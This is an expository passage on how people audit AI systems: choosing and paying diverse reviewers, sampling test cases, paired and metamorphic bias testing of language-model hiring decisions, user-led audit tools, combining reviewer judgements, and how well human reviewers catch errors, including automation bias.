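Researchers call variety in easily observed characteristics, such as age and sex, "objectual" diversity. They call variety in less visible characteristics, such as skills, values and experience, "functional" diversity. Objectual diversity is easier to manage, but it doesn't necessarily influence people's judgements more.

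In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked 329 people in the US to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a bail score could fairly use each of eight facts about a defendant, including the current charge, juvenile offences and race. The average rating rose by 0.24 points with each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, or almost a point between the extremes. Age, gender, race and education had no significant relationship with the average.

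People with different politics ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order. A liberal panel and a conservative panel would probably agree that the current charge is fairer to use than race, but they might disagree about whether a juvenile record is fair enough to use. Political balance therefore matters more when a panel has to decide which facts are fair enough than when it only has to find the worst problems.

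Experience also seemed to matter. The roughly 48 respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than the others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested nine characteristics besides politics against eight facts. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant results in those 72 tests, and they found four. The two results about bail hearings were the strongest, so they deserve a follow-up study. But people attend hearings as defendants, relatives, victims or lawyers, and the analysis doesn't distinguish between them.

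Van Berkel and colleagues studied diversity within groups. They had 30 crowd workers judge 11 facts alone and another 60 judge them in groups of three. Group members voted privately, discussed each fact, and voted again if they had disagreed. Groups that were more mixed in age, gender, race and income agreed more often with the majority of all participants. The paper plots this for the 20 groups but gives no effect size. Groups with an appointed leader agreed with the majority on 86% of the facts, compared with 73% for people working alone.

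Van Berkel and colleagues acknowledge that a group can agree with the majority and still be wrong. A mixed group resembles the whole sample more closely than a uniform one does, so it would tend to match the majority even if diversity did not improve its reasoning. The majority also accepted a defendant's sex as a basis for prediction, so a group that unanimously rejected it would have scored lower. The evidence that the workers understood the task is stronger. The researchers had invented two of the facts, height and dominant hand, and drawn graphs that linked them to reoffending, but most workers rejected both.

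Overseers can't dismiss demographic factors altogether. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021), a later experiment with 80 people, found that gender and education did influence judgements of fairness, as did the way the researchers displayed the data.

Overseers can choose factors for a particular audit by asking what a person would have to know, want or have lived through to judge the outputs differently. For a bail score, the factors include having been detained and holding strong views about crime. For an image generator, they include having a disability shown in the images. The list has to be short, because even five factors with four values each make 1,024 combinations.

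A small panel can't show which characteristics matter. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues calculated that they needed about 260 people to detect a medium-sized difference between the 15% of a sample who share a characteristic and everyone else, so overseers must rely on earlier research or run a large pilot.

### How companies recruit users

Companies that try to recruit suitable reviewers often can't find them. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies. All 12 had involved users in testing AI products, because fairness toolkits and internal tests missed too much. One team had used fictional profiles to imagine how artists would react to its recommendations, but a team member concluded that a group of white people couldn't truly understand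 Black artists' perspectives that way.

All 12 practitioners paid their user auditors. They held interviews and focus groups, hired crowd workers or built reporting tools into their products. Six relied heavily on personal networks and existing relationships with users, so they had trouble reaching communities they didn't already know. One US company with few Asian employees struggled to find Japanese and Korean users to judge its labels for the sea between the two countries, which disagree over its name. Another team tried to account for every combination of identities and was overwhelmed by the categories.

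The reports were also hard to use. All 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to convince managers and colleagues, but a user's account of why an output is offensive is hard to reduce to a number. A product manager called one practitioner "distracting and counterproductive" for offering a complex story when developers wanted a percentage. Yet five of the 12 had involved users partly because direct quotations persuade colleagues. A team probably needs both quotations, which can show that a harm is serious, and counts of how often it occurs.

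Commercial interests affect which reports lead to changes. Eight practitioners said that companies would put some users' concerns ahead of others'. One expected their business team to favour a group of researchers from a major institute over a single user from a community college. Another described a vicious cycle in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before approving a study with a marginalised community, but that evidence didn't exist because the company had never considered those people as users.

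Of the 12 practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed, six feared bad publicity, and all had trouble obtaining demographic information because of privacy and legal concerns. Other companies may find it even harder to involve users, because these practitioners were all passionate about reducing harm, and three of them involved users on their own initiative, outside their official roles.

### Representation and the requester's influence

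Crowd platforms make recruitment quick, but their participants aren't a cross-section of the public. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues made extra efforts to recruit conservatives and other under-represented people. Even so, 61% of their respondents had a degree, compared with 30% of the US population, and only 11% were 55 or older, compared with 28%.

Van Berkel and colleagues describe their sample as close to the US population, but part of that comparison is wrong. They compare their share of Hispanic participants, 3.3%, with a census figure of 2.7%, which is actually the share of people who report two or more races. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues give the census figure for Hispanic people as 18%.

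An unrepresentative crowd can still find problems, but it can't show how widely the public shares an objection. Overseers who need to know this have to recruit a representative sample or at least adjust the results for known differences between the crowd and the public.

Quotas can also make one person the spokesperson for a whole group. Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, ran an experiment with 103 people, 35 of them disabled, a share that would satisfy almost any quota. But 21 participants were neurodivergent, only four had a mobility-related disability, and one was blind or visually impaired. Very few could say from experience whether a picture of a wheelchair user was accurate. It is better to recruit several people with the relevant experience, so that they can disagree with one another.

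Even well-chosen reviewers can report only what the task allows. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, that label images for clients, and conducted 24 interviews. They found that clients' interests and categories shaped the labels, and that people in the industry largely took those categories for granted. The staff were preparing training data rather than auditing, but a crowd worker who can answer only "offensive" or "not offensive" is similarly constrained.

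On many platforms, requesters can also refuse to pay for unsatisfactory work and admit only workers with a high approval rate (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022, *Trustworthy Human Computation*). Grgić-Hlača and colleagues and van Berkel and colleagues recruited only workers with approval rates above 95%. These controls help exclude people who click at random, but they also give workers a reason to avoid being the only one who objects. Overseers can reduce this pressure by checking attention with a few questions that have known answers and paying for all other judgements, whatever the answer.

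Asking reviewers an open question, such as what else bothered them about the output, lets them raise problems the overseers hadn't thought of. Half of the practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study worried that more detailed guidance would teach users to think like the product team.

### Pay, training and support

Setting pay by the expected length of a task can underpay the people who take it most seriously. Van Berkel and colleagues paid $4 for a task they expected to take 20 minutes, aiming to match the highest state minimum wage at the time, $11.50 an hour. The task took 23.7 minutes on average, so participants earned about $10 an hour. Groups without a leader took 26.7 minutes and earned about $9 an hour. Overseers who want reviewers to discuss their judgements should time a pilot first or pay by the hour. By comparison, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' respondents earned about $12.50 an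 hour, and Mack and colleagues set pay at $20.

Training can teach other reviewers some of what affected people know. In the 2026 experiment, participants rated ten generated images of disabled people, eight of which contained stereotypes. Some then read a one-page guide based on what disabled people had said in earlier research. Others got feedback on each image from an AI model, and the rest got both or neither. Everyone then rated the images again.

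People who read the guide became less willing to use the stereotyped images, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The AI feedback had no significant effect, and participants followed its advice even when it was wrong. People who read the guide also became less confident in their judgement, perhaps because they had learned how complicated the subject is.

The guide didn't make its readers equivalent to disabled reviewers. It covered only known stereotypes, and Mack and colleagues found that some participants were willing to use a stereotyped image so that the person in it would "look" disabled.

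Reviewing can also harm the reviewers. Deng and colleagues warn that the people best able to recognise an insult are often those it targets, and compare the possible psychological harm to that suffered by content moderators. Overseers should describe the material in advance, limit the hours, let reviewers skip anything without losing pay, and offer counselling. Once reviewers identify a pattern, software can sometimes count further instances, as it did with the wheelchairs, so nobody has to look at thousands more images.

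### A panel for a bail score

Suppose the county wants to know whether its bail score should use juvenile records. The overseers assemble a panel of 12:

| Member | Places | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician with no ties to the vendor | 1 | Can show how the score's errors would change without juvenile records |
| Public defender and prosecutor | 2 | Know how juvenile offences reach a defendant's file, and have opposing interests |
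| Judge who uses the score | 1 | Knows how the score affects a hearing |
| Former defendants who have had a bail hearing, at least two with a juvenile record | 4 | Know what detention costs and what a juvenile record does or doesn't say about an adult |
| Victim of a crime by someone on bail | 1 | Knows what can happen when a score is too lenient |
| Residents with no experience of the courts: a liberal, a moderate and a conservative | 3 | Politics affects how strict people are about the use of such facts |

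The statistician presents evidence but doesn't vote, because technical expertise doesn't settle which errors are worse. Four places are for former defendants, so that none of them has to speak for all defendants. None has an open case, because they would find it hard to contradict a judge who might soon rule on it. Members vote privately before they discuss anything.

The overseers don't reserve places on the panel by race or sex, because the evidence that a panellist's race or sex affects judgements about bail is weak. They still check that the panel isn't heavily skewed towards one race or sex, since the studies could have missed smaller effects and defendants might reasonably distrust a panel that included nobody like them.

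Three residents are too few to represent public opinion, so the overseers also survey 400 crowd workers. A single county may not have that many crowd workers, so the overseers recruit across the state and adjust the results for politics and education. The results are less certain than those from a random sample of 400 people, which would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

The eight former defendants, victims and residents each receive $50 an hour for 12 hours, including training, for a total of $4,800. The statistician works 30 hours at $150 an hour, for $4,500, and the survey costs $1,200 at $3 per person. The county therefore pays $10,500, plus platform fees and the salaried time of the judge and the two lawyers. The vendor can answer the panel's questions but cannot be a member, because it would be judging its own product.

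## Building the test cases and combining the judgements

The county's panel can't read every bail score the court has used, so someone has to choose which cases it sees. If the overseers pick 30 defendants whose scores already looked odd, the panel may find many faults without learning how often the software makes them. The overseers then have to combine 11 separate votes into a finding, which can lose important information.

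### Choosing the inputs

A random sample gives every real case the same chance of selection, so the share of faulty scores in the sample estimates the share among all the court's cases. The main difficulty is that the sample may include too few people from small groups. Suppose the court scored 10,000 defendants last year, 500 of them women. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 women, too few to estimate precisely how often women's scores are faulty.

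The overseers could draw 150 women and 150 men instead. If the panel finds faults in 18 of the women's scores and 6 of the men's, the rates are 12% and 4%. The combined figure, 24 out of 300 or 8%, would be too high because women are half the sample but only 5% of defendants. Weighting each rate by the group's real share gives an overall rate of 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.4%.

Outsiders rarely have the records they need to draw such a sample, so they may have to rely on what volunteers record. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) calls this a crowd-sourced or "mystery-shopper" audit. *MonitrLLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by collecting people's ordinary conversations with a model, together with what they wanted from it and whether they felt they got it.

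Auditors can also search deliberately for failures. For the bail score, a defence lawyer might look for defendants who have old juvenile records and whose names resemble others in the files. One confirmed mix-up proves that the software can confuse two people. But 20 mix-ups in 50 hand-picked files wouldn't mean that 40% of all scores are wrong, because the lawyer chose files where mistakes were likely.

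A matched pair is two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the defendant's sex. If the outputs differ, the auditor knows that this one difference caused it.

| How auditors choose cases | Do they learn how common a fault is? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real cases | Yes, for the period sampled | Needs access to the records |
| Extra cases from small groups, weighted afterwards | Yes, overall and for each group | Needs data on who belongs to which group |
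| Records from volunteers | Only if volunteers resemble other users | Volunteers may differ in ways nobody measured |
| Deliberate search | No, only that the fault exists | Depends on the searcher's knowledge and persistence |
| Matched pairs | Only among pairs like those tested | Misses the effect of anything the auditor doesn't vary |

Auditors who need both kinds of evidence can first search for faults to learn what they look like, then count them in a random sample.

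### What a clean sample can show

Suppose the panel examines *n* random cases and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Auditors usually rule out any rate that would make their result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out therefore satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

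Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. For the bail score, 300 clean cases put the upper bound at about 1%, so as many as 100 of last year's 10,000 scores could still be faulty. The rule slightly overestimates the bound for small samples. It gives 15% for 20 clean cases, while the exact calculation in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives 13.9%.

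*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule applies separately to each subgroup. If a random sample of 300 people includes 15 women, all 15 could have clean scores even if the fault rate for women were as high as 18%. With 150 women, all with clean scores, the upper bound on that rate would be about 2%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to reviewers. If they notice only half of the faults, 300 apparently clean cases are consistent with a true fault rate as high as about 2%, double the usual bound.

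The sample also has to resemble the cases the system will handle. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists this as a separate requirement from sample size. A bail score that passes on last year's defendants may fail after a change in the law brings in people charged with a new offence, and testing it on more of last year's cases would not reveal the problem.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result helps to tell a worse system from a better one. Suppose one system fails once in 1,000 prompts and another fails half as often. The worse system is 77% as likely as the better one to produce 520 clean prompts in a row, so a clean result barely distinguishes them. If both failure rates were ten times higher, the figure would drop to 7%, and a clean result would be strong evidence for the better system. A test of this size can therefore reassure people about common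 faults, but it provides almost no evidence about rare disasters. A skilled search for rare disasters is more efficient, provided that it would find them in a dangerous system and not in a safe one.

### Paired applications and metamorphic testing

Matched pairs are the simplest form of metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs when nobody knows the right output. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, divide the method into four steps. An auditor of a hiring program would carry them out as follows:

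1. Choose a source input, such as an application for an office job from a candidate called Greg.
2. Transform it into a follow-up input by changing the name to Jamal and leaving everything else alone.
3. Run the program on both applications.
4. Check the relation, which here requires the two decisions to be the same.

If the program invites Greg and rejects Jamal when their applications differ only in name, it has a fault, even if the auditor doesn't know whether either man deserves an interview. Test cases can also check relations other than equality. For example, adding a relevant qualification should never lower a candidate's score.

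A relation is a necessary condition for correct behaviour, so breaking it reveals a fault but satisfying it proves little. For example, a program that rejects everybody satisfies the relation that Greg and Jamal should be treated alike. The relation also has to be right for the software being tested. Zheng and colleagues give the example of software that labels sentences positive, neutral or negative, where changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" shouldn't change the label. If the software gave star ratings instead, a different answer would be correct and the test would raise a false alarm.

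Language models present a further problem because the same input can produce different outputs. According to Zheng and colleagues, this can happen even with settings meant to prevent it. Auditors should therefore submit some applications twice without changing them. If the decision changes in 4% of identical pairs and 5% of pairs with different names, most of the 5% is noise.

Economists used paired applications to test employers long before anyone used them to test software. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs, and those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job postings and asked 14 language models to answer "yes"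 or "no" to whether they would offer a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in most pairs. In the other 1,396, it chose only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. If names made no difference, each count would have been about 698. The excess of 510 for White-named candidates, divided by all 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

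Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain such a lopsided split. With *b* and *c* as the two counts, the statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*). Here it is 509²/1,396, or about 186, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. Each job posting appeared in four pairs, so the pairs weren't fully independent, but treating each posting as a single unit didn't change any of the conclusions.

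None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. An employer who audits a hiring tool therefore learns little about how it will behave once the vendor replaces the model inside it.

The overall gap can also understate how often names affect decisions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For Gemma-4-31B, changing the name changed the interview decision in 547 pairs, or 2.3%, but the gap was only 0.7 points.

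Pairs also can't reveal a bias if auditors didn't think to vary what triggers it. Claude 3 Haiku had no clear racial gap but favoured women by 5.8 points, so an audit that varied only race would have missed its largest bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an internal Amazon tool that had learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". Changing only the first name on a CV wouldn't have exposed that.

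The choice of signal and question can matter as much as the choice of group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues of more than 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. An auditor could conclude that a model favours or disfavours a group, depending on the signal. The paper also describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and whether they asked the model to rate or rank the applicants made about as much difference as the names did.

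This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, since detecting a gap of under one percentage point takes thousands of pairs. But it does mean auditors should repeat a paired test with several signals and more than one form of question before generalising from it.

### Tests that users design

Users sometimes find faults that a company's own tests miss. In 2020, people noticed that Twitter's program for cropping pictures tended to focus on white faces and on women. Lam, Pan and colleagues report in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that Twitter had apparently tested the program for racial and gender bias before launch and found none.

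Such discoveries usually depend on luck, and companies may not know what to do with the reports. Deng and colleagues, who had interviewed 12 practitioners about this difficulty, presented a workflow and online platform called WeAudit in 2025. They began with formative studies of 11 users and 7 AI practitioners, which found that users needed help noticing and explaining harms, while practitioners needed findings they could act on.

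The workflow, which supports audits of image generators, has five activities. Suppose a user suspects that a generator portrays older workers badly:

- **Comparing.** She looks at pictures for "an office worker" beside pictures for "an older office worker" and notices that the older people look confused by their computers.
- **Reflecting.** She considers who could be harmed and how, drawing on her own experience of applying for jobs at 60.
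- **Reporting.** She records the prompts, what she saw and why it matters, so that a developer doesn't receive only a complaint that the pictures are offensive.
- **Discussing.** Other users respond, and one of them may point out that the older women look more helpless than the older men.
- **Verifying.** Other people check whether the pattern in the report holds up.

Comparing outputs lets a user test a vague suspicion, much as a matched pair does, but the user decides what to vary. The user also needs to verify any apparent pattern, because image generators produce different pictures each time and four unflattering ones might be due to chance.

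Deng and colleagues evaluated WeAudit in a three-week study with 45 users, then interviewed 10 industry practitioners working on generative AI. They found that WeAudit helped users notice potential harms, think them through, and describe them in ways that practitioners could act on. They also used feedback from both groups to identify further ways to support users.

This is encouraging evidence about the quality of reports, but it has limits. Users chose the prompts, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often the generator produces harmful pictures in ordinary use. Nobody has a full list of an image generator's faults, so the study can't measure what share of them users found. A practitioner who calls a report useful in an interview may still fail to get the product changed. Discussion could also weaken verification if the people checking a report have already read many comments agreeing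 with it. A group that hasn't seen the discussion would provide a better check.

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndieLabel, which extends one person's opinions to thousands of cases. It audits Perspective API, a program that many publishers use to score online comments for toxicity. Reading thousands of comments would take days, so the user rates only about 20, on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". These comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with extra ones near the borderline.

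The tool then predicts how the auditor would rate the rest using collaborative filtering, a method online shops use to recommend products. It looks for patterns in the ratings many people gave to Perspective's training data, and uses the auditor's 20 answers to work out which of those people she resembles. This takes about 30 seconds. The auditor then picks a topic, sees where the program probably disagrees with her, reads the comments and writes a report. A whole audit takes about half an hour, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022).

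In a trial, 17 people with no technical background found problems that expert audits had already identified. They also raised less familiar ones, such as Perspective missing veiled hate and penalising slurs that the targeted communities had reclaimed.

WeAudit helps people examine a few outputs closely and learn from one another, while IndieLabel gives one person a view of a large dataset. IndieLabel can count probable disagreements in that dataset, which WeAudit can't do for an image generator, but the count only compares Perspective's ratings with a prediction of that person's opinion. If the prediction is wrong, an apparent fault in Perspective may be a fault in IndieLabel, so the auditor has to read real examples before reporting a pattern. IndieLabel also needs training data that includes each rater's individual answers, and many companies keep only an average or keep the data secret.

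Neither tool was built around a particular community. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study conducted with educators in Hawaiʻi, finds that researchers have paid less attention to tools designed for specific communities and the harms they experience.

### Measuring agreement

Once reviewers have judged the cases, overseers usually check how far they agree. The simple percentage of matching judgements can overstate this. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 captions, but have only 5 of those in common. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 90%. But two people who each flagged 10 captions at random would agree on about 82%.

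Cohen's kappa, the statistic on which Bandy's two coders first scored 0.42, corrects for this. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Here it is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, so the reviewers achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa compares two people, but a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, handles larger panels and cases that some reviewers skipped.

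A low agreement score can mean that the instructions were vague, that some reviewers clicked at random, or that reviewers hold different views. Better instructions solve the first problem and attention checks reduce the second, but either remedy would only hide a real difference of opinion.

People differ systematically in what they judge toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A moderator can use these differences to see who will find a site unpleasant to use.

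Overseers can look for signs that reviewers' disagreement is meaningful. They can ask reviewers to judge a few cases again without warning. Someone who keeps changing their answer may be guessing, while someone who gives the same unusual answer twice probably means it. Overseers can also test whether opinions divide along a characteristic they chose in advance, and read the reasons reviewers give. IndieLabel's participants disagreed about a slur for people with an intellectual disability. Some objected only when a comment used it as an insult, and others thought it should never appear in their community. Overseers could give reviewers clearer instructions about which of these rules to apply, but the overseers would then be choosing the rule.

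### Three ways to combine judgements

Suppose 100 reviewers judge a joke about disabled people that a moderation program left online. Of the 80 reviewers who aren't disabled, 8 (10%) object. Of the 20 disabled reviewers, 14 (70%) object. The joke passes by 78 votes to 22.

**Majority voting** works well when a question has a right answer. If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than any one of them, at 32%.

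Researchers have improved on simple voting by giving accurate workers more weight. Kashima and colleagues describe ways to estimate a worker's accuracy from questions with known answers, or from the pattern of responses when no answers are known. They also describe reversing the answers of workers who are nearly always wrong, since those workers have probably misread the instructions.

These methods are useful for deciding whether a caption mentions a wheelchair, but they could make matters worse for the joke. A program that assumes there is one right answer may mistake the 14 disabled objectors for careless workers because they keep disagreeing with most people, and then give their votes less weight.

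Weighting the panel to match the population doesn't help either. If disabled people were only 5% of a site's users, the estimated share of users who object would fall from 22% to 13%. That estimate might be accurate, but it describes users in general rather than disabled users.

**Group-by-group reporting** keeps the 70% objection rate among the 20 disabled reviewers separate from the 10% rate in the other group. The smaller group's 95% interval is wide, at roughly 48% to 85%, but it is well above the other group's interval of 5% to 19%. A report should give each group's size as well as its percentage, and should say that 6 of the 20 disabled reviewers didn't object. Overseers also have to name the groups beforehand so that they don't mistake a chance difference for a real one.

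Even with separate rates, the overseers still need a rule for deciding whether the joke should stay online, preferably one they set before seeing the results. For example, they could send any output for further review if half of an affected group objects to it.

**Deliberation** can uncover reasons that votes leave out. An objector might explain that the joke repeats a taunt many disabled people heard at school, and some of the other 80 might change their minds. But this depends on who is in each group. If the overseers divided the 100 reviewers into random groups of five, about 32% of the groups would have no disabled reviewer and another 42% would have exactly one. In those groups, either nobody would raise the objection or one person would have to explain it to four others. Overseers could run fewer groups, with two or three disabled members in each, and record the votes before and after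 discussion. If objections disappear, overseers can ask whether people heard a good argument or gave in.

For a factual question, majority voting takes little effort and is usually sufficient. For a question about offence or fairness, reporting results by group is the safer default because overseers can calculate the overall rate from the group rates, but not the reverse. Deliberation is worth the effort when the groups differ and nobody understands why.

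### Language models as test writers and graders

Ten names, 50 jobs, 20 CVs and five ways of wording the question make 50,000 combinations. Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models*, consider testing every combination impractical. They rank metamorphic relations by how varied their test sentences are, so that auditors can run the most promising ones first, and report that this makes fairness testing more effective. *GenFair* (2025) generates varied test cases by dividing the possible inputs into classes, altering them and testing values at the edges. On GPT-4.0 and LLaMA-3.0, it found faults that fixed templates missed.

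Language models can do more of this work. Zheng and colleagues describe studies in which models read a system's documentation or code, propose metamorphic relations, write the follow-up inputs and produce the test program. Some models work as agents that generate tests, run them, check the results and try again.

People still need to check that a proposed relation is necessary. A model might suggest that changing an applicant's age should never affect a hiring decision, which is wrong for a 15-year-old applying to serve alcohol. People also need to read a sample of the transformed inputs. A model that rewrites an application in another dialect may drop a qualification, and the auditor would then mistake a fair decision for discrimination.

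Grading needs more care because an automated grader's mistakes directly affect the measured fault rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty. A grader that catches 90% of the faults but wrongly flags 2% of the good outputs would flag 90 + 198 = 288. The apparent fault rate would be 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and fewer than a third of the flagged outputs would be faulty. Kaur points out that a stricter judge also produces a higher failure rate without any change in the system. Two audits are therefore comparable only if they used the same grader and instructions.

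People should check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged outputs. Checking only the flagged ones would reveal the false alarms but not the ten faults the grader missed. Even if reviewers read 300 of the 9,712 unflagged outputs and find nothing wrong, about 97 faults could remain by the rule of three.

Overall accuracy can also hide whose judgement the grader has copied. A grader that learned from majority votes would approve the joke about disabled people. It would agree with 78% of reviewers overall, but with 90% of those who aren't disabled and 30% of those who are. Overseers who use such a grader should compare its judgements with each group's separately, and return the cases where the groups disagree to human reviewers.

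## How well people notice a system's errors

Sending difficult cases to human reviewers helps only if the reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying this ability with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a faint signal from background noise. They treat errors as the signal, and count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

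### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer's check of an output can end in four ways. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags.

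These rates depend on the reviewer's sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and on how much evidence they need before they object. Someone who objects to everything has a hit rate of 100% and no sensitivity at all. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted work:

- sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
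- threshold: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A *d*′ of 0 means the reviewer flags right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to flag outputs.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and reviewers flag 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. They raise 14 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only one flag in eight is justified. Their *d*′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8, which means they distinguish wrong outputs from right ones fairly well. Their *c* is about 0.4, which means they lean slightly towards accepting outputs.

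If the reviewers change every output they flag, they correct the ones that were wrong but introduce errors into the ones that were right. The 6 errors they missed remain and they add 98 new ones, so the error rate rises from 2% to 10.4%.

If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, reviewers correct a share *pH* of all outputs and spoil a share (1 − *p*)*F*. They reduce the error rate only if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *H*), which here is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. The same reviewers would therefore reduce errors in a system that is wrong 20% of the time but add errors to one that is wrong 2% of the time. As developers make a system more accurate, its reviewers have to become more accurate too, or they will eventually introduce more errors than they correct.

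Adding a second reviewer may not be enough to reduce errors. If an output changes only when two independent reviewers with the same abilities both object, they will on average fix 9.8 errors and make 9.8 correct outputs wrong, so the error rate stays at 2%.

Reviewers could also object less often. They would object only when a piece of evidence is more common among wrong outputs than among right ones by at least a threshold ratio. To find the best threshold, overseers divide the number of right outputs by the number of wrong ones, here 980/20 = 49, and multiply the result by how much it matters to judge a right output correctly relative to a wrong one. If both matter equally, the threshold is 49. Under the usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread, these reviewers would then catch about two errors and spoil one right output. With this sensitivity, even the best threshold would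 only reduce the errors from 20 to 19.

If missing an error is 25 times as bad as spoiling a right output, the best ratio is about 2, almost exactly the threshold that produced the 98 false alarms. Whether those reviewers object too readily therefore depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* favours frequent alarms in software that checks pills, because a false alarm may cause a minor disruption while a miss could lead to a dispensing error.

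Accuracy alone doesn't reveal a reviewer's threshold for flagging an output as wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 outputs are wrong. One reviewer catches 45 of them and raises 15 false alarms, while another catches 35 and raises 5. Both judge 80 outputs correctly. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that an AI tool can shift its users' threshold without changing their measured performance.

Langer and colleagues point out that the counts for unfair outputs also depend on the chosen standard of fairness. A recruiter with a stricter standard than her employer's would seem to raise many false alarms, even if she applied her own standard accurately.

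### Automation bias, vigilance and lost skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a job because people do it unreliably, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people can't concentrate for long on a machine that rarely goes wrong, and they lose skills they don't practise.

Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) draw on this research in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* to argue that checking for errors after the fact fails when a system is highly reliable, because people become complacent and less vigilant. A reviewer who reads 50 outputs a day from the system in the example will come across about one error a day. If developers cut the error rate to 0.1%, that falls to about one every 20 working days.

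Automation bias makes people less likely to notice a system's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide it into errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where people act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Even specialists make errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, which shows that expertise offers only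 partial protection. The product was simulated and its error rate was high, so these results don't predict how often radiologists go wrong in a hospital.

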